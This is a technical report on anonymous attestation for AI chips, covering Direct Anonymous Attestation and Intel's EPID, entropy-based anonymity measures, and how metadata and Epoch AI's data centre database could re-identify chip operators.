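# Small anonymity sets and metadata leakage in anonymous attestation of AI chips

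## Anonymous chip reports and how anonymity is measured

Anonymous attestation of AI chips is a proposed way for a chip to prove facts about itself to an outside party without revealing which chip it is. An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, configuration or activity that a remote party can check. Data centres already use attestation for security. For example, a hospital that rents a graphics processor (GPU) in someone else's building can confirm that the processor is genuine and runs the expected firmware before it uploads patient records. Governments or treaty bodies could in principle use the same mechanism to check how large AI systems are trained and run. Operators, the companies and state bodies that run the chips, have commercial and sometimes military reasons to keep such details from one another, which makes a signature that hides the signer appealing.

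Cryptographers have had such anonymous signatures since 2004, when they were developed for the security chips in ordinary computers, which have a great many owners. Frontier AI chips, by contrast, are run by few operators at a modest number of sites (a site is one data centre campus under one operator). However well the signature hides the sender, a report, meaning one attestation message from a chip or its host machine, still arrives from a network address at a particular time. An outsider may be able to work out who sent it by matching those facts with records of electricity use or chip deliveries. This is called re-identification, and its success depends on how many possible senders there were at the start and on who is trying to identify them.

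### How a chip attests

*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes the basic exchange. The manufacturer builds a unique pair of keys into the device, one secret and one public, and vouches for them with a certificate. The device signs claims about itself and sends them with the certificate to a verifier, the party that receives and checks reports. The verifier compares the claims with a policy and grants or withholds some privilege. Attestation does nothing for security if the verifier only files the reports in a log that nobody reads.

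The most important claims are usually measurements. A measurement is a short number computed from a piece of software so that any change to the software changes the number. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) covers NVIDIA systems whose hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at start-up. A chain of certificates ties that signature to the manufacturer.

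*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the same NVIDIA technology, describes the keys and certificates involved. Each GPU leaves the factory with a secret identity key fused into the silicon and a matching certificate. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. Whoever checks the report must check a chain of five certificates, from the GPU's own up to NVIDIA's root certificate, before reading it. NVIDIA also runs an online service that does this checking. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and NVIDIA, the service fetches the reference measurements, validates the signatures, compares the report with the reference measurements and returns a signed result. NVIDIA offers the service for anything from one GPU to a worldwide fleet.

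This design identifies the chip every time. The device certificate is unique and does not change, so two reports that carry it can be linked to the same GPU, and anyone with the maker's sales list can trace the certificate to the buyer. Cloud customers often want this because, as the Trusted Computing Group points out, a serial number lets them confirm that they got the physical machine they were promised. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) observes that NVIDIA's attestation establishes the device and its firmware but not the machine's location.

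### Signing as a member of a group

An anonymous signature proves that the signer belongs to a group without showing which member signed. The crudest way to get one is to put the same secret key into every chip. As Camenisch (2007) notes in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, this fails once a single chip leaks the key, because verifiers can no longer tell real chips from fakes. An early industry standard instead used a middleman called a "privacy certification authority". The chip made a fresh key, proved its identity to the authority, and got back a certificate for that key. The verifier saw only the fresh key and its certificate. But the authority had to take part in every transaction, and if it shared its records with the verifier, the verifier could identify each chip.

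Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), devised by Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen, works without a middleman in everyday use. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton et al., 2026) describes it as two protocols. The chip runs the first, called joining, to enter the group. It sends an issuer, which may be the manufacturer, evidence that it is a genuine device. The issuer checks the evidence and returns a credential, which is in effect its signature on a key that belongs to the chip. The issuer uses one key pair for the whole group and gives verifiers the public key.

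The chip runs the second protocol, signing, for each report. It scrambles the credential with fresh random numbers and attaches a proof that it holds a valid credential for a key whose secret half it knows. The verifier checks the proof against the group's public key and learns only that some member signed. The issuer knows which credential it gave to which chip but cannot recognise the scrambled version, so colluding with the verifier does not help it identify the chip.

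Schnorr's identification protocol is the simplest building block for proving possession of a secret without revealing it. Let g be a public element of a group of prime order q, and let y = g^x be the public key for a secret x. The prover picks a random number r and sends t = g^r. The verifier replies with a random challenge c. The prover answers with s = r − cx (mod q), and the verifier checks that t = g^s · y^c. The check succeeds because g^(r − cx) · g^(cx) = g^r. The random r masks x in the answer, and a prover who did not know x could prepare a correct answer for at most one value of c. To turn this exchange into a signature, the prover computes c as a hash of the protocol's values and the message, which binds the proof to that message. DAA uses longer proofs of the same family that also hide the chip's public key and credential.

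With each signature, the chip also reveals a value N = ζ^f, where f is its secret key and ζ is a number called the base. The scheme allows either the chip to pick a random base each time or the verifier to prescribe one. If the chip picks a random base, its values of N look unrelated. Reports are unlinkable only in this case, meaning that an observer cannot tell whether two reports came from the same sender. If the verifier prescribes the base, the same chip produces the same N every time, and the verifier can spot a key that signs suspiciously often. A regulator that wanted to count each chip only once would presumably prescribe the base, and N would then serve as a pseudonym for each chip until the regulator changed the base.

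Nobody can open a DAA signature later to see who made it, which makes it hard to expel a compromised chip. Intel's variant, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), addresses this by making each device prove that it did not produce any signature on a blocklist. Standardisation has stalled for now, as the draft by Birkholz and colleagues expired in September 2026 during its working group's last call for comments. The NVIDIA scheme described above relies on individual certificates, so anonymous reports from NVIDIA GPUs would need a new design.

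### What the proof leaves out

A valid DAA signature shows that a member of the group signed this exact content. Whether or not the verifier can name the signer, it also sees metadata, meaning facts about a report other than its signed content, such as the source address, arrival time, message size and number of similar messages. *Towards measuring anonymity* (Díaz, Seys and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes data anonymity, which concerns a message's content, from connection anonymity, which concerns how the message travels. DAA addresses the first. Díaz's doctoral thesis (2005) treats anonymous communication as an essential building block for private applications because data at the communication layer can reveal what the application conceals.

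*Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann, 2026) discusses schemes in which a device obtains an anonymous token from one party and presents it to another. It lists small anonymity sets, timing and network identifiers among the things that can weaken unlinkability in these schemes. The document is an early draft and contains no measurements, but these three items come close to describing the AI chip case.

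The signed content can also identify the device, even if the signature is anonymous. Birkholz and colleagues require that the evidence itself not uniquely identify the device. Ounsworth and colleagues warn that hashes of customised software and lists of attached hardware quickly become fingerprints, sets of details that together identify one device even though no one detail does. If only one operator ran a particular firmware build, the build's measurement would identify that operator however good the cryptography was.

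Anonymity also depends on the host, the server that contains the chip. Camenisch notes that the host handles all of the chip's communication, so corrupted host software can always break anonymity by adding an identifier to each message. In a data centre, the operator controls the host and wants the chip to stay anonymous, so deliberate sabotage is unlikely. The exception would be reporting software that the operator installs at the request of the chip maker or the regulator.

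The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes anonymous attestation as showing that a device is "one of a large set". Birkholz and colleagues say that the group must be large enough to stop the verifier from identifying the device, but they don't specify its size or how to define it. Counting devices gives a fair idea of how many owners might be behind a signature from a home computer, but not behind one from an AI chip. Measures of anonymity show how far the device count is from the number of possible owners.

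### Anonymity sets and entropy

The anonymity set is the set of all candidates who, for a given observer, could have sent a message. David Chaum introduced the idea in 1988 and used the size of the set to measure anonymity. In 2002, two groups of researchers independently criticized this measure. Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, used the example of a mix. A relay forwards messages so that the recipient does not see the sender's address, and a mix is a relay that also shuffles them. One type of mix always holds back a few randomly chosen messages for the next round. Any message that ever entered might still be inside, so the anonymity set grows without limit. But a message leaving the mix is far more likely to come from a recent sender than from one who used it last month, and an observer who knows this is much less uncertain than if everyone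 in the set were equally likely.

Both groups turned to entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The observer gives each candidate i a probability pᵢ of being the sender, and the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy H is zero when the observer is certain who the sender is, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when all N candidates are equally likely. In *On the Fundamentals of Anonymity Metrics*, Andersson and Lundin explain H as a lower bound on the average number of yes-or-no questions an observer needs answered to find the sender. They also convert H into an equivalent number of people, 2^H. If five users have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16 of being the sender, the entropy is 1.875 bits. Since 2^1.875 is about 3.7, the sender is as well hidden as in a group of 3.7 equally likely people.

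"Effective size" here means 2^H. Serjantov and Danezis used the term for H itself, but Andersson and Lundin objected that a figure in bits does not behave like the size of a set. Díaz and colleagues divided H by its maximum to get a "degree of anonymity" between 0 and 1, and suggested roughly 0.8 as an adequate minimum. However, this measure does not reflect the size of the anonymity set, which is the main worry for AI chips. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that two equally likely senders score a perfect 1.

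### The twelve-site example

An invented population makes the difference concrete. Five operators, A to E, run twelve sites with two million chips between them.

| Operator | Sites (thousands of chips) | Total (thousands) | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 400, A2 200, A3 100 | 700 | 35% |
| B | B1 300, B2 150 | 450 | 22.5% |
| C | C1 250, C2 100 | 350 | 17.5% |
| D | D1 200, D2 50 | 250 | 12.5% |
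| E | E1 100, E2 100, E3 50 | 250 | 12.5% |

The sizes in the table are made up, and real counts of sites come from sources such as Epoch AI's database. Suppose a randomly chosen chip sends one report with a perfect anonymous signature, and the observer knows only the table. The probability that the report came from A1 is then 400/2,000, or 0.2, and the probabilities for the other entries are calculated the same way.

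| What the observer wants to name | Candidates | Entropy | Effective size | Degree of anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip | 2,000,000 | 20.9 bits | 2,000,000 | 1.00 |
| The site | 12 | 3.3 bits | 10 | 0.93 |
| The operator | 5 | 2.2 bits | 4.6 | 0.95 |

All three rows pass the 0.8 threshold comfortably, even though the last one describes a crowd of fewer than five. Under Serjantov and Danezis's rule for adding entropy across groups, the total equals the entropy over the groups plus the average entropy within each group, weighted by the group's probability. Of the 20.9 bits here, 2.2 concern the operator, 1.1 concern which of that operator's sites sent the report, and 17.6 concern which chip within the site. Few outsiders have any use for knowing which chip it was. If every operator doubled its fleet, the uncertainty over chips would rise by one bit, but the uncertainty over operators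 would not change.

### How an observer narrows the candidates

Metadata changes the probabilities through Bayes' rule. If e is a new piece of evidence, the updated probability of candidate i is

P(i | e) = P(e | i) · P(i) / Σⱼ P(e | j) · P(j)

Each candidate's new probability is its old probability multiplied by how likely the candidate was to produce the evidence, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to one.

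Suppose the report arrives through a particular network carrier, and the observer believes that B sends 90% of its reports through that carrier and every other operator sends 10%. Multiplying B's earlier probability of 0.225 by 0.9 gives 0.2025, and multiplying the other four operators' combined probability of 0.775 by 0.1 gives 0.0775. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, B is at 72%, A at 12.5%, C at about 6%, and D and E at between 4% and 5% each. The anonymity set still has five members because no operator's probability is zero, but the effective size has fallen from 4.6 to 2.6.

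Even 2.6 may sound safer than it is, since the observer can now name B and expect to be right almost three times in four. Entropy averages over all the candidates. Díaz and colleagues mention an older measure, from Michael Reiter and Aviel Rubin, that uses only the individual user's probability. That figure may be more useful to an operator that fears accusation, so quoting both seems sensible.

Linking reports quickly weakens anonymity. Suppose two reports come through the carrier and the observer can tell that one operator sent both. If the operator's choices of carrier are independent, the evidence counts twice, and the probability that B sent them rises to 96%. Without the link, the probability stays at 72% for each report. A shared network address is enough to link the reports to one operator, so the observer does not need to link them to the same chip, as a fixed DAA base would allow.

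### Who is looking

An anonymity measurement applies only to a particular observer. Díaz and colleagues say that a result no longer holds once the assumptions about the attacker change. They classify an attacker by whether it controls part of the system or only taps its channels, whether it only listens or also interferes, and whether it sees everything or only a part. Ounsworth and colleagues distinguish the verifier, the party that relies on the verifier's result, and the eavesdropper. They add that encryption helps against the eavesdropper but does not limit what the verifier learns.

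Five observers matter for AI chips. The descriptions below of what each one sees are inferred from its position and have not been tested experimentally.

| Observer | What it sees of the reports | What else it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Only totals or results that the verifier publishes | News, building permits, satellite pictures |
| A competitor | Its own reports and the published totals | Industry contacts, shared suppliers and landlords |
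| The chip maker | Every report with its metadata, if it runs the verification service | Sales and delivery records, the list of device certificates |
| A regulator | Every report with its metadata, if it is the verifier | Licences, site declarations, the power to demand records |
| A rival state | Addresses, times and sizes on the networks it can tap | Intelligence services, satellites, trade data |

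A competing operator that keeps copies of its own reports can exclude itself from the anonymity set, just as Díaz and colleagues exclude users under the attacker's control. When A looks at a report that it did not send, only B, C, D and E remain as possible senders, and the effective size is 3.9 before A has examined any metadata. If A signed its reports openly, everyone else could exclude it too, which would reduce the other operators' anonymity.

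### What an operator might want hidden

Operators could have three different secrets, and a leak of one need not expose the others.

The first is the operator's name, for which the anonymity set is the 4.6 operators. A company might want to hide its name if a report showed something embarrassing, such as outdated firmware, or if it had never admitted to owning such chips.

The second is which site did what. This can be sensitive even when the company's name is public, since it may show where the company trains its next model or which campus is idle. Once the observer knows that A sent the report, A's three sites form an anonymity set with an effective size of 2.6. For C, which has one large and one small site, the effective size is 1.8.

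The third is capacity, which can leak even when no name is attached. Suppose that every chip sends one report a day and that all of a site's reports share a network address. The verifier can then learn each site's size by counting the daily reports from each address. If it also knows the sizes in the table, it can identify A1, B1, C1 and B2 from the count alone, because no other site matches them. Those four hold 55% of all the chips. A count of 100,000 could come from A3, C2, E1 or E2. Averaged over all chips, the uncertainty about the site drops from 3.3 bits to 0.65, an effective size of about 1.6. Real observers have only rough estimates of site sizes, and not every chip would report every day, so an actual match would be less exact.

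## Epoch AI's database: how many sites could have sent a report

In the twelve-site example, the observer starts with a complete list of sites and their sizes. The closest public equivalent for real AI chips is a free database from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The database contains no attestation reports, but an observer could use it to list the possible senders and give each one a probability before looking at a report's address or timing.

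At the end of November 2026, the database covered 99 AI data centres, whose computing hardware could draw 15.7 gigawatts (GW) in total. This measure, called IT power, leaves out cooling. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they stand close together, usually within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or facility operator. This report defines a site in nearly the same way.

### From cooling equipment to chips

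According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news, social media or other databases, and then look for it in satellite images. They can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by the large cooling units around the building or on its roof, the rows of backup generators, and the electrical substation. Permits provide some details that the images lack. Backup diesel generators normally require an air quality permit, and the application may include the number of generators, blueprints and the owner's name.

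The cooling units matter most because the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that it can predict a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The step from power to chips is

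number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Here the overheads cover everything else in the servers and the other computing equipment in the building. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. It then converts the chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of one NVIDIA H100.

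OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips, is unusually well documented. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives each of the eight buildings 103 megawatts (MW) of IT power, a figure reported by the developer, Crusoe. Epoch AI believes that the first building holds about 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, or roughly 2 kilowatts per GPU including its share of the other equipment. Each GPU has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so the building is equivalent to 127,000 H100s and the whole site to 1,019,000. Satellite images helped date the opening of each building. In September 2026 an Oracle executive said that six buildings, with 618 MW, had been delivered, which matches the figure of 103 MW per building.

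Most sites offer fewer cross-checks. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, a satellite image shows seven cooling towers beside one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI estimated the towers' capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW by the industry's standard ratios. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at only 79 MW. The towers evidently have far more capacity than the computers need, so estimating IT power from them takes considerable judgement even when their capacity is read correctly.

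Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its chip estimates are less certain. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a cut in the estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, because the researchers had changed their minds about which chips were inside. The site's power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW.

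Sites with similar power can differ widely in computing capacity, depending on their chips. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 169 MW and only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI believes that it uses the H20, a chip that NVIDIA weakened to comply with US export controls. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents for a site in Inner Mongolia that has almost the same power but uses Huawei's Ascend chips. At Abilene's ratio of H100-equivalents to power, 170 MW would support about 210,000.

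These errors would make it harder to match daily report counts to sites. Matching worked well in the twelve-site example because the observer knew the exact sizes. Suppose the observer has only estimates, which for simplicity equal the example's sizes, and keeps as a candidate every site whose estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the count. A count of 300,000 now fits A1, B1 and C1, which belong to three different operators. If all the sites that fit a count are equally likely, the average uncertainty rises from 0.65 bits to about 1.7, and the effective size doubles from 1.6 to 3.2. The effective size would be larger if the observer also allowed for the one estimate in five that is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

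### What satellite images add and miss

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared the images with dated company announcements. The study is not a fully independent check, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's database.

The main case was a data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Images from May 2024 show fenced construction yards at the site five months before Khazna announced the project. An operator that doesn't announce a new campus therefore can't count on the campus staying off the list until it opens.

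The study's other case was Colossus, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. An aerial survey found 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had been offered permits for 15. Estimates of the site's power based on its cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. These estimates would place Colossus among the larger sites but would not distinguish it from others of similar size.

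Ordinary satellite images do not show chips, server racks or indoor cooling, and they reveal little about what a finished site is doing. The Federation of American Scientists considers them poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Epoch AI found Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, by scanning images, but it already knew the county from a newspaper. Amazon's standard design, which can house tens of thousands of chips, has no obvious cooling fans outside. Small data centres in ordinary commercial buildings are even harder to spot.

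### The largest sites and their owners

The top of the list is short. Epoch AI ranked these five sites highest by computing capacity at the end of November 2026:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
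| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle exceed 1 GW of IT power. Abilene also passes 1 GW if cooling and other overheads are included, since Epoch AI puts its total at 147 MW per building, or almost 1.2 GW for all eight. With Epoch AI's usual allowances for overheads, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta fall just short. When Epoch AI launched the database, it forecast in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that five sites would pass 1 GW during 2026.

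Each of the five sites in the table has a different owner, so an observer who works out which site sent a report also learns who owns the chips, but may not learn who was using them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users: SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), its competitor Anthropic, and Cursor, which makes programming tools. At Abilene, by contrast, OpenAI's role is public, so identifying the site exposes both the owner and the user.

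Counting operators across the whole database is harder because some entries are guesses. In October 2026, for example, Epoch AI changed the listed chip owner of one Chinese site from the data centre company VNET to ByteDance, and marked the new entry as speculative. At least eleven companies own chips at the 99 sites, based on the entries that Epoch AI treats as reliable. That count doesn't measure how unequal the companies are, so effective size is more useful.

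Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the combined share of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71%. The calculations here assume that the other four split their 46% equally and that a randomly chosen unit of capacity sends the report. If one company owned the remaining 29%, the effective number of owners would be 5.5. If twenty equal companies owned it, the effective number would be 13. An observer who knew that one of the big five had sent the report would be as uncertain as if there were 4.7 equally likely owners, almost the same as the 4.6 operators in the twelve-site example.

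The companies that develop the most advanced AI are a similarly small group. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI each used in December 2025. The estimates range from 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI to 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, and the effective number of users is again 4.7. But together the five used about 6.1 million, only about 30% of the world total implied by Google's share.

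### The long tail

Most AI chips, then, run frontier developers' workloads only some of the time or not at all, and many are outside the best-known sites. When the database launched, its 13 sites, all in the United States, held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, a share Epoch AI gives as about 15%. An observer who treated those 13 sites as the full anonymity set would have left out most of the world's AI chips.

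Coverage has improved a lot since then. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. It generally includes sites planned to reach about 100 MW of IT power, with a lower threshold outside the United States, so much of the missing capacity is probably at smaller sites. If the missing capacity used as much power per unit of computing as the covered capacity and were all at 50 MW sites, there would be about 370 of these sites. The number would be about 80 if coverage were 79%, and about 730 if it were 30%. Even 80 more would nearly double the number of sites.

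By contrast, an older Epoch AI dataset covers many smaller systems. In *GPU Clusters*, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues estimated that it still captured only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025. They also withhold the names of Chinese systems and round their specifications.

The database's largest gap is in China, which had only three of the 86 sites listed in September 2026. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 data centre facilities in China, run by over 60 companies. That count includes ordinary data centres, so it overstates the number of possible senders. Still, the city of Ulanqab alone had attracted 84 data centre projects by the end of 2025, most of them for AI, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became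 an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, because the Chinese totals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leave out chips imported in breach of export controls.

The gap matters less for the largest sites. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put its capacity at roughly 7% of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 has since grown, so the figure is now between 5% and 6%. To estimate Horinger's capacity, Epoch AI's researchers looked for parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers and the blurred colours of spinning fans. They then assumed that 76% of the racks were full, the rate reported for the surrounding district. The estimate could be far too low and Horinger would still be much smaller than the five largest sites. China could have a site of a million H100-equivalents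 that outsiders haven't noticed, but it would need enormous cooling and power equipment.

### How a report's contents shrink the set

A verifier has to know a chip's model to check its firmware, so an anonymous report would probably include the model. Amazon designs its Trainium chips and installs them in its own data centres, so an anonymous signature from the group of all Trainium chips would hide which chip signed but leave Amazon as almost the only possible owner. Google's TPUs offer slightly more anonymity, because Epoch AI also lists 125,600 of the latest model at Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses. NVIDIA's B300 is much more widely spread, appearing in the database at sites belonging to at least seven owners, including small ones such as Firmus in Australia.

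A chip generation also has fewer owners when it is new. The first operator to install it has an anonymity set of one until another operator does the same. Epoch AI projects that a single site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will have about 197,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, the generation after the B300. If that site began reporting before any other site had Rubin chips, the model number would identify it.

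A minimum cluster size can be just as revealing. The table below combines the figures above, again assuming that a randomly chosen unit of capacity sends the report.

| What the report includes | Candidates | Effective number of owners |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the sender | All owners worldwide | 5.5 to 13, or more |
| Site of at least 750,000 H100-equivalents | 5 sites, 5 owners | 4.8 |
| Site of at least 1 million | 2 sites, 2 owners | Just under 2 |
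| Trainium chip | Almost only Amazon | About 1 |
| Location in China | Possibly dozens of owners | Unknown |

The two rows for cluster size treat Epoch AI's estimates as exact. If the true sizes could be 1.4 times the estimates, New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta might also exceed 1 million, and a public observer would have to keep all five sites as candidates. That might give Oracle or SpaceXAI a little more anonymity, but a chip maker with delivery records would have much more accurate figures.

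Knowing that a report came from the United States may barely narrow the candidates, because most of the known large sites are there. Texas alone has 15 of the 99. In a country with few AI sites, even a modest cluster could stand out. Knowing that it came from China would rule out most of the entries in the database, but would leave a long list of candidates that a foreign observer cannot see well, though the Chinese authorities presumably can.

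The anonymity set is therefore small for reports from the largest clusters, from chips that one company designs for itself, and from the first sites to receive a new generation. A report from a common NVIDIA model, with no location or cluster size, could have come from hundreds of sites, although a few large owners would still be the most likely sources. The cluster size that narrows the candidates to a few sites also changes over time. In mid-2024 the leading data centres had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a report of at least that many would have left very few candidates. By September 2026 the average site in Globaia's copy of the database had about 160,000.

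## Intel's anonymous attestation scheme and why servers stopped using it

Intel's ordinary processors provide the nearest working precedent for anonymous reports from AI chips. In 1999 Intel gave its Pentium III processor a serial number that software could read, then dropped it from later models after privacy campaigners objected. Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a variant of Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), lets a processor prove it is genuine without revealing such a number. Intel began building EPID into its products in 2008 and had shipped more than 2.4 billion keys by 2016. Streaming services, for example, used them to check that a device was secure enough to play protected films.

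From 2015 Intel also used EPID for Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature that runs a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot normally read. SGX brought anonymous attestation to servers, but Intel left EPID out of its newer server processors and later closed the service that checked EPID signatures.

### How a processor joins and signs

Under DAA, a verifier could block a stolen key only if the thief published it, unless the scheme gave up some unlinkability (Brickell and Li, 2007, *Enhanced Privacy ID*). Brickell and Li designed EPID to address this problem. They later shortened its signatures from 2,800 bytes to 257. Their paper *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* describes the version that Intel adopted for SGX.

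To set up a group, the issuer picks a secret number γ and publishes a group public key that depends on it. A processor that wants to join picks its own secret f and a random number y′, and sends

C = h₁^f · h₂^y′

where h₁ and h₂ are public. The random y′ hides f from the issuer. The processor also proves that it knows both numbers. The issuer then picks two more random numbers, x and y″, and returns them with

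A = (g₁ · C · h₂^y″)^(1/(x + γ))

where g₁ is public too. Computing A requires γ, so only the issuer can admit members. The processor now holds a credential for f, and the issuer has never seen f.

For each signature, the processor chooses a base B and computes K = B^f. These are ζ and N in the DAA scheme. The processor then gives a Schnorr-style proof that it knows f and holds a valid credential for it, and the verifier checks this proof against the group public key. As part of the proof, the processor picks a random number r, called a nonce. It publishes c, a hash of the message and other values, and s = r + cf (mod p), where p is the order of the group.

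As in DAA, signatures are unlinkable if B is random, but can be linked if the processor derives B from an agreed name. In SGX, the company that wrote the enclave program, not the owner of the machine, chose between these options when it registered with Intel. If the company chose linkable signatures, Intel's service returned a pseudonym consisting of B and K with each result.

Swami (2017), in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*, objects that SGX signatures were never truly unlinkable, because the first 128 bits of the base name always held the software company's ID. That seems too strong, since the base name was 256 bits long and K still changed every time if the other half was random. The fixed half identified the company whose program was running, which matters a good deal when there are few companies, but it did not identify the processor.

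### Revocation lists

One of EPID's two lists for expelling members holds stolen secret keys. For each key fᵢ on the list, the verifier checks whether B^fᵢ equals K, and rejects the signature if it does. The check also works on old signatures, so anyone who has kept them can pick out the ones that the key's processor signed. Brickell and Li intended this as a penalty. With AI chips, it could also affect other chips at the same site. If the site's reports share a network address, identifying one chip's old reports would also show who sent the rest.

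The second list is for stolen keys that nobody has found. It holds the values (Bᵢ, Kᵢ) from suspicious signatures, and a processor must prove for every entry that Kᵢ ≠ Bᵢ^f, meaning it did not make that signature. A processor that made one of the signatures cannot produce the proof, so it cannot sign. For each entry, the signer computes three exponentiations, the slow step in this kind of cryptography, and the verifier computes two. Batching the proofs reduces these to two and one. Brickell and Li expected the list to stay short because extracting a key from hardware is difficult. Swami points out that it could still grow long, because nobody can tell whether two suspicious signatures came from the same processor, so both must be added.

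Each entry also lengthens the signature, and Swami finds it surprising that a signature of varying length could be anonymous. Length alone reveals little, since all members using the same list produce signatures of the same length, but it would distinguish a chip using an out-of-date list.

Whoever controls the list has a much better way to find a sender. Suppose a regulator receives an anonymous report of outdated firmware, puts that report's B and K on the list, and then asks chips at each site to sign something openly, perhaps during an inspection. The chip that sent the report will be unable to sign, which identifies its operator. Brickell and Li's proof of anonymity does not cover this case, because it assumes the attacker cannot put the signature being traced on the list. The operator can detect this, though, because it can inspect the list and will notice that its chip has failed to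 sign. In SGX, only Intel produced the lists. For AI chips, a body independent of the regulator could approve each entry, though this would slow the response to stolen keys.

### What Intel's service received

An SGX machine sent its signature in an encrypted package, called a quote, to the software company, which forwarded the quote to Intel for checking. Intel therefore saw the software company's network address and not necessarily the machine's. Intel's specification for the service lists the contents of a quote, and *OPERA* (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019) works out what Intel could learn from the exchange.

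| What reached Intel | What it revealed |
|---|---|
| The company's registered certificate and connection | Who was asking, and possibly from which address |
| The time of the request | Roughly when the attestation took place |
| A group number | Processor type and patch level |
| Security version numbers | Patch level in more detail |
| Hashes of the enclave and its signer's key | Which program was running and who had signed it |
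| 64 bytes of attached data | Whatever the program had put there |

The group number is the item most relevant to anonymity sets. Intel put processors of the same type and patch level in the same group, and its service could declare a whole group out of date. According to Chen and colleagues, each group had millions of machines.

The same rule would divide AI chips by owner, because an operator tends to update its fleet in a planned rollout. In the twelve-site example, suppose all chips are the same type, and B and D have installed a new patch but A, C and E have not. The patched group has 700,000 chips but only two possible owners, with an effective size of 1.9. The other group has 1.3 million chips and three possible owners, with an effective size of 2.7. Averaged over all chips, the uncertainty about the operator falls from 2.2 bits to 1.3, and the effective size falls from 4.6 to 2.4.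 While only D has installed the patch, all 250,000 chips in the patched group belong to D.

A chip could instead prove only that its firmware is on an approved list, without showing which version it runs. If all five operators' versions were on the list, the effective size would stay at 4.6. The verifier could no longer see how quickly a patch was spreading, and it would have to accept old versions until slow operators caught up.

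The company's certificate could reveal more than the group number, because Intel accepted requests only from registered companies and so knew which one had forwarded each quote. If AI operators had to forward their own chips' reports under such a system, the verifier would always know the operator, and the effective size of the anonymity set would be 1 no matter what the signature hid. If another party collected and forwarded the reports, its certificate would reveal nothing about the operator, but that party would see where the reports came from.

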